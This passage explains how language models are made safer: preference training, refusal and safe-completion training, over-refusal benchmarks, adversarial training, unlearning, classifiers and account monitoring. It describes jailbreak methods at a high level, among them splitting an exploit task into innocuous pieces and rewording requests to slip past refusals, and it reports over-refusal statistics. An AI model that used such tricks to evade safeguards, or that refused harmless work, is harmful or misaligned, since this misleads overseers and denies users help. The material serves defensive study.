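Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 may exaggerate how much private training weakens a model, because VaultGemma used the data and older design of Gemma 2. The gap is still large, and it extends to the accuracy of what the model writes. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports an average score for factual accuracy on AI topics of 43.2 percent for VaultGemma and 51.9 percent for Gemma 3.

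Since the hospital starts from a downloaded model, it could use clipping and noise only when training that model on patient notes. This would protect the notes, but the base model could still reveal private details from its web training data. Google warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

### Records and facts

Differential privacy limits the effect of one record on the trained model, so its protection depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each repeated sequence separately.

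Repeats weaken the guarantee quickly. Removing one record can multiply the probability by up to e^ε, so removing all eleven can multiply it by up to e^(11ε), ignoring δ. With ε = 1, that is about 60,000. A guarantee that sounds strong for one note would therefore give Anna Berg almost no assurance, although this limit is a worst case and her actual risk could be much lower. If the hospital removed the repeated passages first, the guarantee would protect her better.

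The hospital could also count all of a patient's notes as one record and clip their combined gradient. It knows which notes belong to whom, while a developer training on web pages usually can't tell which pages describe the same person. But the model would learn less from patients with long histories, who often have the most complicated illnesses.

Even this would not protect a fact that appears in other people's records. A model has to learn from facts that many records share, or it could not learn that chest pain can signal a heart attack. But if Anna Berg has an inherited illness, her sister's and cousins' files may all mention it as family history, so a model could still learn about her illness even if everything in her own file were removed.

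## Changing how a trained model behaves: preference training, refusals and unlearning

Once a model has learned Anna Berg's history or can write a convincing refund letter, it is too late to filter the training data, so the developer has to change the trained model. Preference training makes good answers more likely, which mainly reduces inappropriate output. Training a model to refuse mainly limits misuse, and adversarial training makes those refusals harder to get around. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as a patient's history or the steps for making a weapon.

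### Learning from comparisons

Preference training begins with people comparing answers, as the nurses at the invented hospital did. Nobody can compare every answer a model might write, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

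P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose a patient describes chest pain and a numb arm. The reward model gives 2 points to an answer that tells him to call an ambulance and 0 to one that suggests slow breathing. The formula gives a predicted probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent, that a person would choose the ambulance answer. If the nurses chose it less often than that, training would move the two scores closer together.

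The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But a reward model only imitates human judgement, and the language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximizes:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

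KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer written by the trained model, the probability that the trained model gives it is divided by the probability that the starting model gives it. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

The best possible trade-off comes from multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model can give only the two answers above and picks the ambulance answer 10 percent of the time.

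| β | Probability of the ambulance answer after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |

A small β lets the reward change the model a great deal, so mistakes in the reward also do more damage. If the reward model had learned the nurses' preference for reassurance, the same calculation would have made the dangerous answer more common.

Multiplying a probability, as the formula does, can make an answer rare but doesn't bring its probability to zero. The model can still write the reassuring answer, and a different prompt may make it likely again.

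Variants of preference training include methods in which another model does much of the judging, and direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both are mentioned in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025).

Developers can also train a model to answer differently for different users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using post-training to set stricter limits for users whom the service knows or predicts to be under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for teenagers, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The protection depends on the service judging the user's age correctly.

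### How a model learns to decline

The simplest way to teach refusal is to show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, then reward it for declining similar ones. Models trained this way often repeated a stock refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 study of how models refuse, collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72 percent were identical. The study also found that newer models vary their wording more and explain their refusals.

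OpenAI's later models also learn the rules behind the refusals. According to Yuan and colleagues, the company gives a model a request together with the written policy for that subject, and records the model's reasoning about the policy and its answer. A judge model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but leaves out the policy, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

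Such examples can teach a model to refuse requests because of their wording rather than their purpose, since the wording is easier to learn. If most training requests that contain the word "poison" are paired with refusals, the model may decline to tell a parent which garden plants are poisonous. This is over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a request "that sounds harmful but is actually benign".

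Research on the internal workings of models fits this explanation. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites studies in which the signal that triggers a refusal was separate from the model's assessment of harm, and in which rephrasing a request without changing its content could change the response.

Models that judge requests by their wording answer some harmful ones and refuse some harmless ones. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 in two ways for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the request began "Tell me how".

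### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, published in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Current models pass almost all of it. Researchers have since built harder tests, including OR-Bench and FalseReject. In August 2026 Jordan ran these and other tests on six models, and counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it as one. The last column shows HarmBench, whose requests really are harmful, so a high figure there is good.

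| Share refused by the model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

Haiku 4.5 refused more harmful requests than any other model tested, and also more harmless ones, which suggests that it is cautious about anything that sounds risky. Gemini 3 Flash refused slightly fewer of the harmless FalseReject prompts than Opus 5 but many more of the harmful requests, so models differ in how well their refusals separate the two kinds of request, as well as in how cautious they are.

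The figures for Opus 5 exclude requests blocked by the classifiers around the model. Retraining the model to refuse less would not reduce these blocks. The classifiers blocked another 13.0 percent of the FalseReject prompts and 34.6 percent of the HarmBench prompts. On the hard set of OR-Bench, they accounted for about three-quarters of all the requests that Opus 5 users would have seen declined.

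The choice of prompts makes an even larger difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newer model Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Opus 5 refused 0.09 percent of Anthropic's own harmless prompts, which cover 16 subjects in seven languages. Opus 5 refused 15.7 percent of the prompts in FalseReject. Anthropic's prompts deal with sensitive subjects and the FalseReject prompts are adversarial, so neither figure measures how often the model wrongly refuses ordinary requests. A careful person might also hesitate over some of the prompts that FalseReject labels harmless.

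Researchers don't agree on what counts as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures direct and indirect refusals together as a share of harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale, on which declining the exact request but offering a useful safe alternative is only the second step. The same reply could therefore count as a plain failure in one study and a mild one in another.

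Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" is a less reliable way to count refusals than judging each reply. Across all of Jordan's tests, it would have put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, compared with the judges' 20.9 percent, because the model often opens with an apology and then answers. The same search undercounted refusals by Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally.

Developers try to reduce over-refusal by rewarding helpful answers to harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages two scores on such requests, one that measures helpfulness and one that penalizes refusing. It is still hard to reduce over-refusal while reliably refusing harmful requests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless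 ones.

Written instructions can also change how often a model gives harmful responses and how often it refuses harmless requests. Without any, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 percent of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the standing instructions that Anthropic uses in its own chat service, it gave a harmless response to 99.53 percent of harmful requests and refused 0.34 percent of harmless ones. That is a good trade on these prompts, but a service that receives vastly more harmless requests than harmful ones could still end up with more new refusals than prevented harms.

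### Answering part of a request

Many requests call for something between a full answer and a refusal. For example, a novelist and a thief might both ask how people steal cars, and a general description of the common methods would satisfy the novelist without teaching the thief much.

Since GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to give as much of an answer as its rules allow, which it calls a safe completion. The training looks at the safety of the answer instead of trying to guess the user's intention. During training, one model scores how helpful an answer is (h) and another how well it follows the safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

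r = h × s

The scores in this table are invented, but they show what the formula encourages.

| Answer to the question about car theft | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An overview of common methods, with advice for owners | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. A bare refusal is safe but scores low, so the model learns to offer safe, useful help instead. If a user openly says they want to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal, even when the information is general.

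Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions, and by comparing GPT-5 with the older o3, which had learned refusals. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then judged answers to 2,000 requests from ChatGPT users about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Safety training | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful than its counterpart |
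|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled version 1 | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled version 2 | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In that pair, the model trained on safe completions was clearly more helpful and about as safe. In a larger automated test of about 9,000 prompts, it was also safer on requests whose purpose was unclear, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit subjects.

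On malicious requests, safe completions raised the automated helpfulness score by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives 1 point to a bare refusal and up to 3 to a refusal with concrete alternatives.

When the newer models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. OpenAI has kept the approach, and according to its GPT-6 Astra card, Astra handles harmful requests more safely and helps more with legitimate ones than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models.

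Jordan's work suggests that models will answer some version of many requests they refuse. Jordan took 265 requests that models refused only some of the time, all for usable material such as instructions, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models no longer refused 263 of them.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to add an explanation and a constructive alternative when a model refuses a request, without changing which requests it refuses.

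When a model gives a partial answer, the difficult decision is which details to include rather than whether to respond. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then gave specific advice on making the injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly on purpose and flagged many such answers as harmful because of their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A health worker trying to keep drug users alive might have graded the same answers as not harmful.

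### Training on attacks

Preference training and refusals leave the unwanted answer possible, and a jailbreak can make it likely again. An attacker might disguise the purpose of a request or approach it gradually over several messages. Adversarial training uses such attacks to improve the model:

1. An attacker, usually another language model, writes inputs meant to make the model misbehave.
2. A grader identifies the inputs that worked.
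3. Developers train the model to resist those inputs, and include ordinary tasks so that it doesn't start refusing everything.
4. The attacker tries again on the improved model.

OpenAI also uses this method against prompt injection, with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. This helps protect against leakage, because a model that ignores hidden instructions in an email won't follow them to send the user's files to a stranger.

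New attacks still succeed because training covers only a sample of the possible inputs. The model learns to resist attacks like those in the sample, but attackers can look for different ones. Testing a model on the attacks it trained on would therefore exaggerate its resistance. OpenAI used an attacker not involved in training to write half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapt to the model's replies and found an improvement there too. That result is better evidence that resistance carries over to new methods.

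These are some of the developers' results from 2026:

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's prompt injections in outside material | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1% |

In the cybersecurity figures, every answer other than a refusal counts as a success for the attacker. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of those requests and Sol 59 percent. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI says it built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, and if the cybersecurity tests were built the same way, Sol was bound to do badly. The result for Fable 5.1 includes the classifiers around the model, so it is weak evidence of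 how well the model would have resisted alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded version in November, so the September figures describe an older model.

Even if attacks rarely succeed, a patient attacker can get through by trying many times. OpenAI reports that resistance to prompt injections in outside material rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, which cut the attacker's success rate about eighteenfold. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success after about 55 tries at the old rate and about 1,000 at the new one. For this reason, OpenAI also scores its models by whether they resist all n attacks in a series, which is much harder than doing well on average.

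Tests with well-known jailbreaks become less informative as models improve. To test GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted an academic test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests, and removed the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. Newer models aren't necessarily more resistant to the remaining examples. The faster version of GPT-5.2 did worse on them than the faster version of GPT-5.1, although OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader.

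Some attacks contain no request that a model could reasonably refuse. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to write working attacks on known software flaws. In ten cases, they split the task into pieces that were each defensive or educational, and left out the overall aim. When they stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them. Four of the ten cases produced a working attack, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. Training a model to judge single requests more strictly would not solve this problem without also blocking ordinary programming work.

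### Unlearning

A model that declines to discuss Anna Berg still has her history in its weights. Unlearning is meant to remove it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that most methods use two collections of text, the forget data, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain data, which stands for everything the model should still be able to do. A common objective is to minimize:

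error on the retain data − λ × error on the forget data

Ordinary training lowers the model's error in predicting text. The minus sign makes training raise the error on the forget data instead, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers call this gradient ascent. Because the error has no upper limit, training can keep improving its score by making Berg's diagnosis ever less likely, even after the model has stopped predicting it. This may damage the model's knowledge of the illness.

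Negative preference optimization treats the data to be forgotten like the losing answer in a comparison. Training pushes down the probability of a passage, and this push weakens as the passage becomes less likely than it was under the starting model. With the method's β parameter set to 1, the push falls to about 18 percent of its original strength once the passage is a tenth as likely as before.

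The hospital could use Berg's notes as forget data and other patients' notes as retain data. It would first have to find all eleven copies of her history, including any that a doctor had altered slightly. To remove hazardous knowledge, a developer might use papers on dangerous viruses as forget data and general biology as retain data. These are harder to separate than one patient's history is from the other notes, because much of the knowledge needed to grow a dangerous virus is also needed to make a vaccine.

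After unlearning, a model usually stops giving the information when asked directly, but it may still contain the knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that some methods fail when testers change the prompt. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that recovered 54 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen text to the prompts.

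Further training is a more demanding test of unlearning. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In one, the tester retrains the model on data like the forget data. If the knowledge comes back, the retraining may have taught it again. In the other, the tester uses different but related data. If a model retrained on general articles about a disease starts to recite a particular patient's history, that history must have survived in the weights, because the articles didn't contain it.

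The survey reports that small amounts of further training on related, harmless text have brought back information that models had supposedly forgotten. It also cites evidence that unlearning by fine-tuning mostly changes how stored knowledge reaches the output, instead of removing the knowledge. It concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge more than erase it.

A successful attack does not always show that a model has hidden knowledge. The survey criticizes one attack that changes the numbers a model receives in place of ordinary words, because the attack is powerful enough to make a model produce facts it has never seen. A fair test compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the material. If the unlearned model picks it up much faster, some of it was probably still there. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, models with defences added after pre-training recovered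 the biology much sooner than the filtered models.

The hospital's model could start to reproduce forgotten text even if nobody attacks it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies syntax, the structure of sentences, as a hidden cause of this failure. Discharge notes follow the same templates for every patient. If shared structure is enough to bring back forgotten text, the hospital could restore part of Berg's history by training its assistant on next year's notes.

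### When changing the answers is enough

These methods change what a model tends to output more reliably than they change the information stored in it. How much this matters depends on the harm. For inappropriate outputs, the problem is mostly what the model tends to say. A patient asking about chest pain isn't trying to elicit bad advice, so making the model much more likely to tell him to call an ambulance protects him, provided that the people who compared answers for the training recognized the better one.

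A fraudster or a hacker will search for prompts that get past a model's refusals. Refusals and adversarial training make misuse harder, and they will stop people who give up after a few attempts. They protect an open-weight model much less, because anyone who can retrain it can train it to stop refusing. They also can't do much about a fake hospital refund letter, because it looks like a genuine one.

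These methods are weakest against information leakage, because a single successful attack can expose everything the training was supposed to hide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first refused to continue a Harry Potter novel, but Ahmed and colleagues got around the refusal and recovered nearly the whole book. The hospital has a safer option for Anna Berg, though few developers of large models could afford it. Her notes entered the weights only when the contractor trained the downloaded model on the clinical records, so the hospital can go back to the original download and repeat that training without her notes.

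## Screening requests and watching accounts after release

The hospital can also protect its patients without changing the model. It controls the service around the model, so it can check who sends a request, screen the text that goes in and comes out, and search its records for patterns afterwards.

### The path of one request

Suppose the fraudster opens a new patient account and again asks for a polite letter from the billing department about a refund. In a fully equipped service, his request would go through six steps:

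1. The service checks his login, which identifies him as a patient. It would turn away a user it had banned.
2. An input classifier scores the request for signs of harm. The wording looks innocent, but the classifier can also use the account type, and patients have no reason to write in the billing department's name.
3. If the request passes, the model answers or declines, as its training taught it.
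4. An output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it, and can stop it partway through.
5. The service stores the request, the answer and the scores in a log.
6. Software, and sometimes a person, searches the log for patterns, such as one account that has asked for forty versions of the same letter.

Each step can catch different things:

| Step | Information leakage | Misuse | Inappropriate output |
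|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | A clerk opening medical notes | A banned user returning | A child using a service for adults |
| Input classifier | A request for someone else's record | An openly harmful request | A message that suggests an emergency |
| Model | A disclosure it has learned to decline | A request it has learned to refuse | A bad answer that training has made rare |
| Output classifier | A name or diagnosis in the wrong answer | Dangerous instructions | Abuse or sexual content |
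| Log and later review | Repeated attempts to find records | A harmful task split into parts | Bad advice that nobody reported |

The output classifier matters most in Anna Berg's case, because the clerk typed only routine appointment details and nothing in the request suggested a leak. But the classifier has to take into account who is reading, since Berg's doctor may need the same paragraph that a billing clerk should never see.

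When a classifier flags a request, the service can also give the model extra instructions instead of blocking the request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes doing this when a classifier suspects that the user wants spam or malicious software. The model usually still answers, and Anthropic stops it from responding in only a narrow set of cases. If the hospital's input classifier recognised the symptoms of the patient with chest pain, the service could likewise instruct the model to tell him to call an ambulance.

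### Choosing a threshold

As with data filters, the operator decides how high a classifier's score must be before the service blocks a request. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the blocked requests are harmful, even though the classifier classifies about 99.5 percent of all requests correctly.

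The ratio is poor because harmful requests are rare. If 10,000 of the million were harmful, the same classifier would block 9,500 of them and about 4,950 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct.

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent people. The middle row below shows the results for the classifier just described, and the other two rows show invented results for other thresholds.

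| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 500 |
| Medium | 95 | 5,000 |
| Low | 99 | 50,000 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if one missed request does more damage than 300 wrong refusals. Moving from medium to low blocks about 11,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one stopped. Few operators would accept that to stop scam letters, but they might accept it to stop instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. It therefore makes sense to use separate classifiers, with separate thresholds, for different harms.

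### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented classifiers of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed them to protect Claude against universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous subject. They focused on these because a novice building a weapon would need reliable answers at many steps. For example, someone with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰). This calculation is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and people can try again.

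The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of example requests and answers of both kinds. Other software translated and reworded them, and the researchers trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

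They first invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no submitted attack got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

An improved version was far more practical. In automated tests with types of jailbreak left out of its training, attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against a model with ordinary safety training and less than 5 percent of the time once the classifiers were added. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000, and running the system took 23.7 percent more computing. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry,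 so chemists and their students would be among the people most affected.

The trial also uncovered a mistake in the software around the classifiers. For a time, the service kept sending up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the request. This was safer but used more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which sends only suspicious conversations to the larger one.

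Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. As a model writes, it calculates many internal numbers for each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harm. Since the model has already calculated the numbers, the probe costs almost nothing. In the finished system, it screens everything and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

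final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Of a million requests, about 55,000 would reach the larger classifier, and the system would refuse about 500.

The researchers again paid people to attack each design, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

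| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

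The last design uses much less computing than the first. If the first used about as much as the 2025 system, the last would add less than 1 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

The gain in safety is less certain, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities and spent different amounts of effort on each design. If the last design were no safer than the first, they would find between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. No tester found an attack that got the last design to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using considerable effort and automated tools.

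Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent in the 2025 study. The updated version of the old design already refused only 0.073 percent of requests, so most of the drop came before the new designs. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of wrong refusals may be lower still.

### When two layers are better than one

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates layered defence with slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a second slice can cover the holes in the first. This works better the less the holes overlap.

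Suppose two layers each miss 10 percent of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses 10 percent of what the first let through, so together they miss 1 percent. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they still miss 10 percent. For cases in between, with ρ as the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 percent, nearly four times the figure for independent layers. The fraudster's letter shows how errors become correlated, since its resemblance to a genuine billing letter misleads the model and both classifiers. A check on his account uses different evidence, so it is more likely to catch what they miss.

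Cunningham and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they tested combined pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and the pair with the probe stopped more attacks and used less computation. The researchers chose the best weights for combining the scores using the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

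Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of the attacks from their human trial:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, so the two did not miss all the same attacks. Even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer to only 16 percent of the requests, probably because people had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were little use.

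Adding layers also adds false alarms. If two independent classifiers each flag 0.5 percent of harmless requests, and a flag from either blocks the request, together they block about 10,000 harmless requests in a million, compared with 5,000 for one classifier. Sending flagged requests to a second classifier before blocking them avoids most of these false alarms, but requests the first classifier misses never reach the second, so the first needs a low threshold for flagging.

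Human review can add another layer of defence. The hospital could have a nurse approve every answer about chest pain, but a patient might then wait too long for urgent advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says human approval is impractical for chat services with millions of users. It also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system more than they should. A nurse who has approved 200 good answers in a row may not read the next one carefully.

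### Are extra toxicity filters redundant?

Han argues that filters for toxicity, bias and stereotypes "might be redundant for most real-world use cases". Most applications use an existing model that has already had safety training, so another filter may add computation but little protection.

For toxicity, the argument is often right. Most of the models that Tong and colleagues tested never failed on direct requests for abuse, hate or stereotyping. Suppose a well-trained model writes 20 abusive answers in a million, and a filter catches 90 percent of them but wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. The filter stops 18 abusive answers and about 5,000 harmless ones. If a poorly trained model writes 2,000 abusive answers in a million, the same filter stops 1,800 of them and still blocks about 5,000 harmless ones.

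The argument assumes that the model has had safety training. The hospital downloaded a base model without any, so its own filter is the main protection against anything the nurses' examples failed to cover. Further training can also weaken the safety training a model already has. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the safety non-profit SaferAI. This shows that a developer cannot assume a capable model comes with safeguards, although the tasks did not measure toxicity.

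The argument fails for misuse, even with a well-trained model. In Sharma and colleagues' layer-by-layer test, the classifiers stopped far more attacks than safety training did. Han's claim does not cover misuse, but a developer who applied it to every filter would remove the classifiers, the more effective layer. Anthropic advises companies that build on its models to add their own safety filters.

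Bias filters may also be of little use, because a filter checks one answer at a time. It cannot detect that the model suggested a lower salary for Lakisha than for Emily, so a lack of alarms is no evidence that the model is fair.

Han's point about the computation required now applies less to companies that run their own models, since a probe adds almost none. But a company that rents a model usually cannot see the internal numbers a probe reads, so it would need a separate classifier. It can find out whether a classifier is worth having by running one for a month without blocking anything and reading what it would have blocked.

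### What single messages do not show

Judging one message at a time works poorly when a group spreads its work over many sessions, as the Yemeni group did with its rocket software. A request to correct a formula or tidy up a program may be only slightly more likely to come from a weapons builder than from a student.

Such weak signs can add up. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and each of its requests is of a kind that malicious users send twice as often as innocent ones. After one request, the probability that the account is malicious is still only about 1 in 5,000. Ten requests multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability to about 9 percent. After 15 requests, it is about 77 percent. This calculation exaggerates the effect because it treats each request as independent evidence, but an innocent student with a rocketry project would also send many similar requests.

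Adding up the evidence requires a record of earlier requests. To handle the volume, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, have a model summarise each interaction and then look for patterns across the summaries in a second round of analysis. Anthropic uses this method to find influence operations that violate its rules only in aggregate. Sumers and colleagues call the work early research, and a summary may leave out the detail that would have revealed misuse.

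Patterns across accounts are harder to find because someone who sends 15 requests from 15 accounts leaves only one weak sign on each. Anthropic's investigators compare activity with normal use to spot changes such as sudden spikes, and they watch hacker forums and other public sources. When many people use a model through another company's app, Anthropic may see them all as a single customer. It therefore invites these companies to send a scrambled code for each user. The code stays the same across requests, so Anthropic can tell which user is causing trouble without learning their name.

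### Bans, age checks and verified professionals

Once a service finds a suspicious account, it can warn the user, limit what the account can do, or close it. A single flag is not enough reason to close an account. If screening wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless requests, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 99 percent chance of being flagged at least once. Even at 0.05 percent, the chance is 39 percent. Anthropic says it investigates patterns of violations and closes accounts in severe cases.

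A ban often only interrupts misuse, because the person can open another account, use a stolen one or switch to another company. Investigating banned accounts can still improve the other defences. After studying 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic was expanding its classifiers and probes to catch the techniques typical of the most dangerous users.

Age checks mainly address inappropriate output. A service can ask for a birth date, which a child can falsify, or estimate age from how someone writes and what they ask about. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its estimate identifies 90 percent of the children but also mistakes 5 percent of the adults for children. The service would protect 90,000 children, miss 10,000, and treat 45,000 adults as children. It could let those adults prove their age with an identity document, but the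 documents it collected would then be a target for thieves. A separate company could check the documents and confirm only that someone is over 18. This would keep the documents apart from the conversations, though that company would still need protection against theft.

Professionals need answers that a service may reasonably withhold from the public. Han gives the example of someone in the chemical industry who needs technical information about explosives. A security expert testing a bank's defences may send the same requests as a burglar all day, so account monitoring would soon flag the expert.

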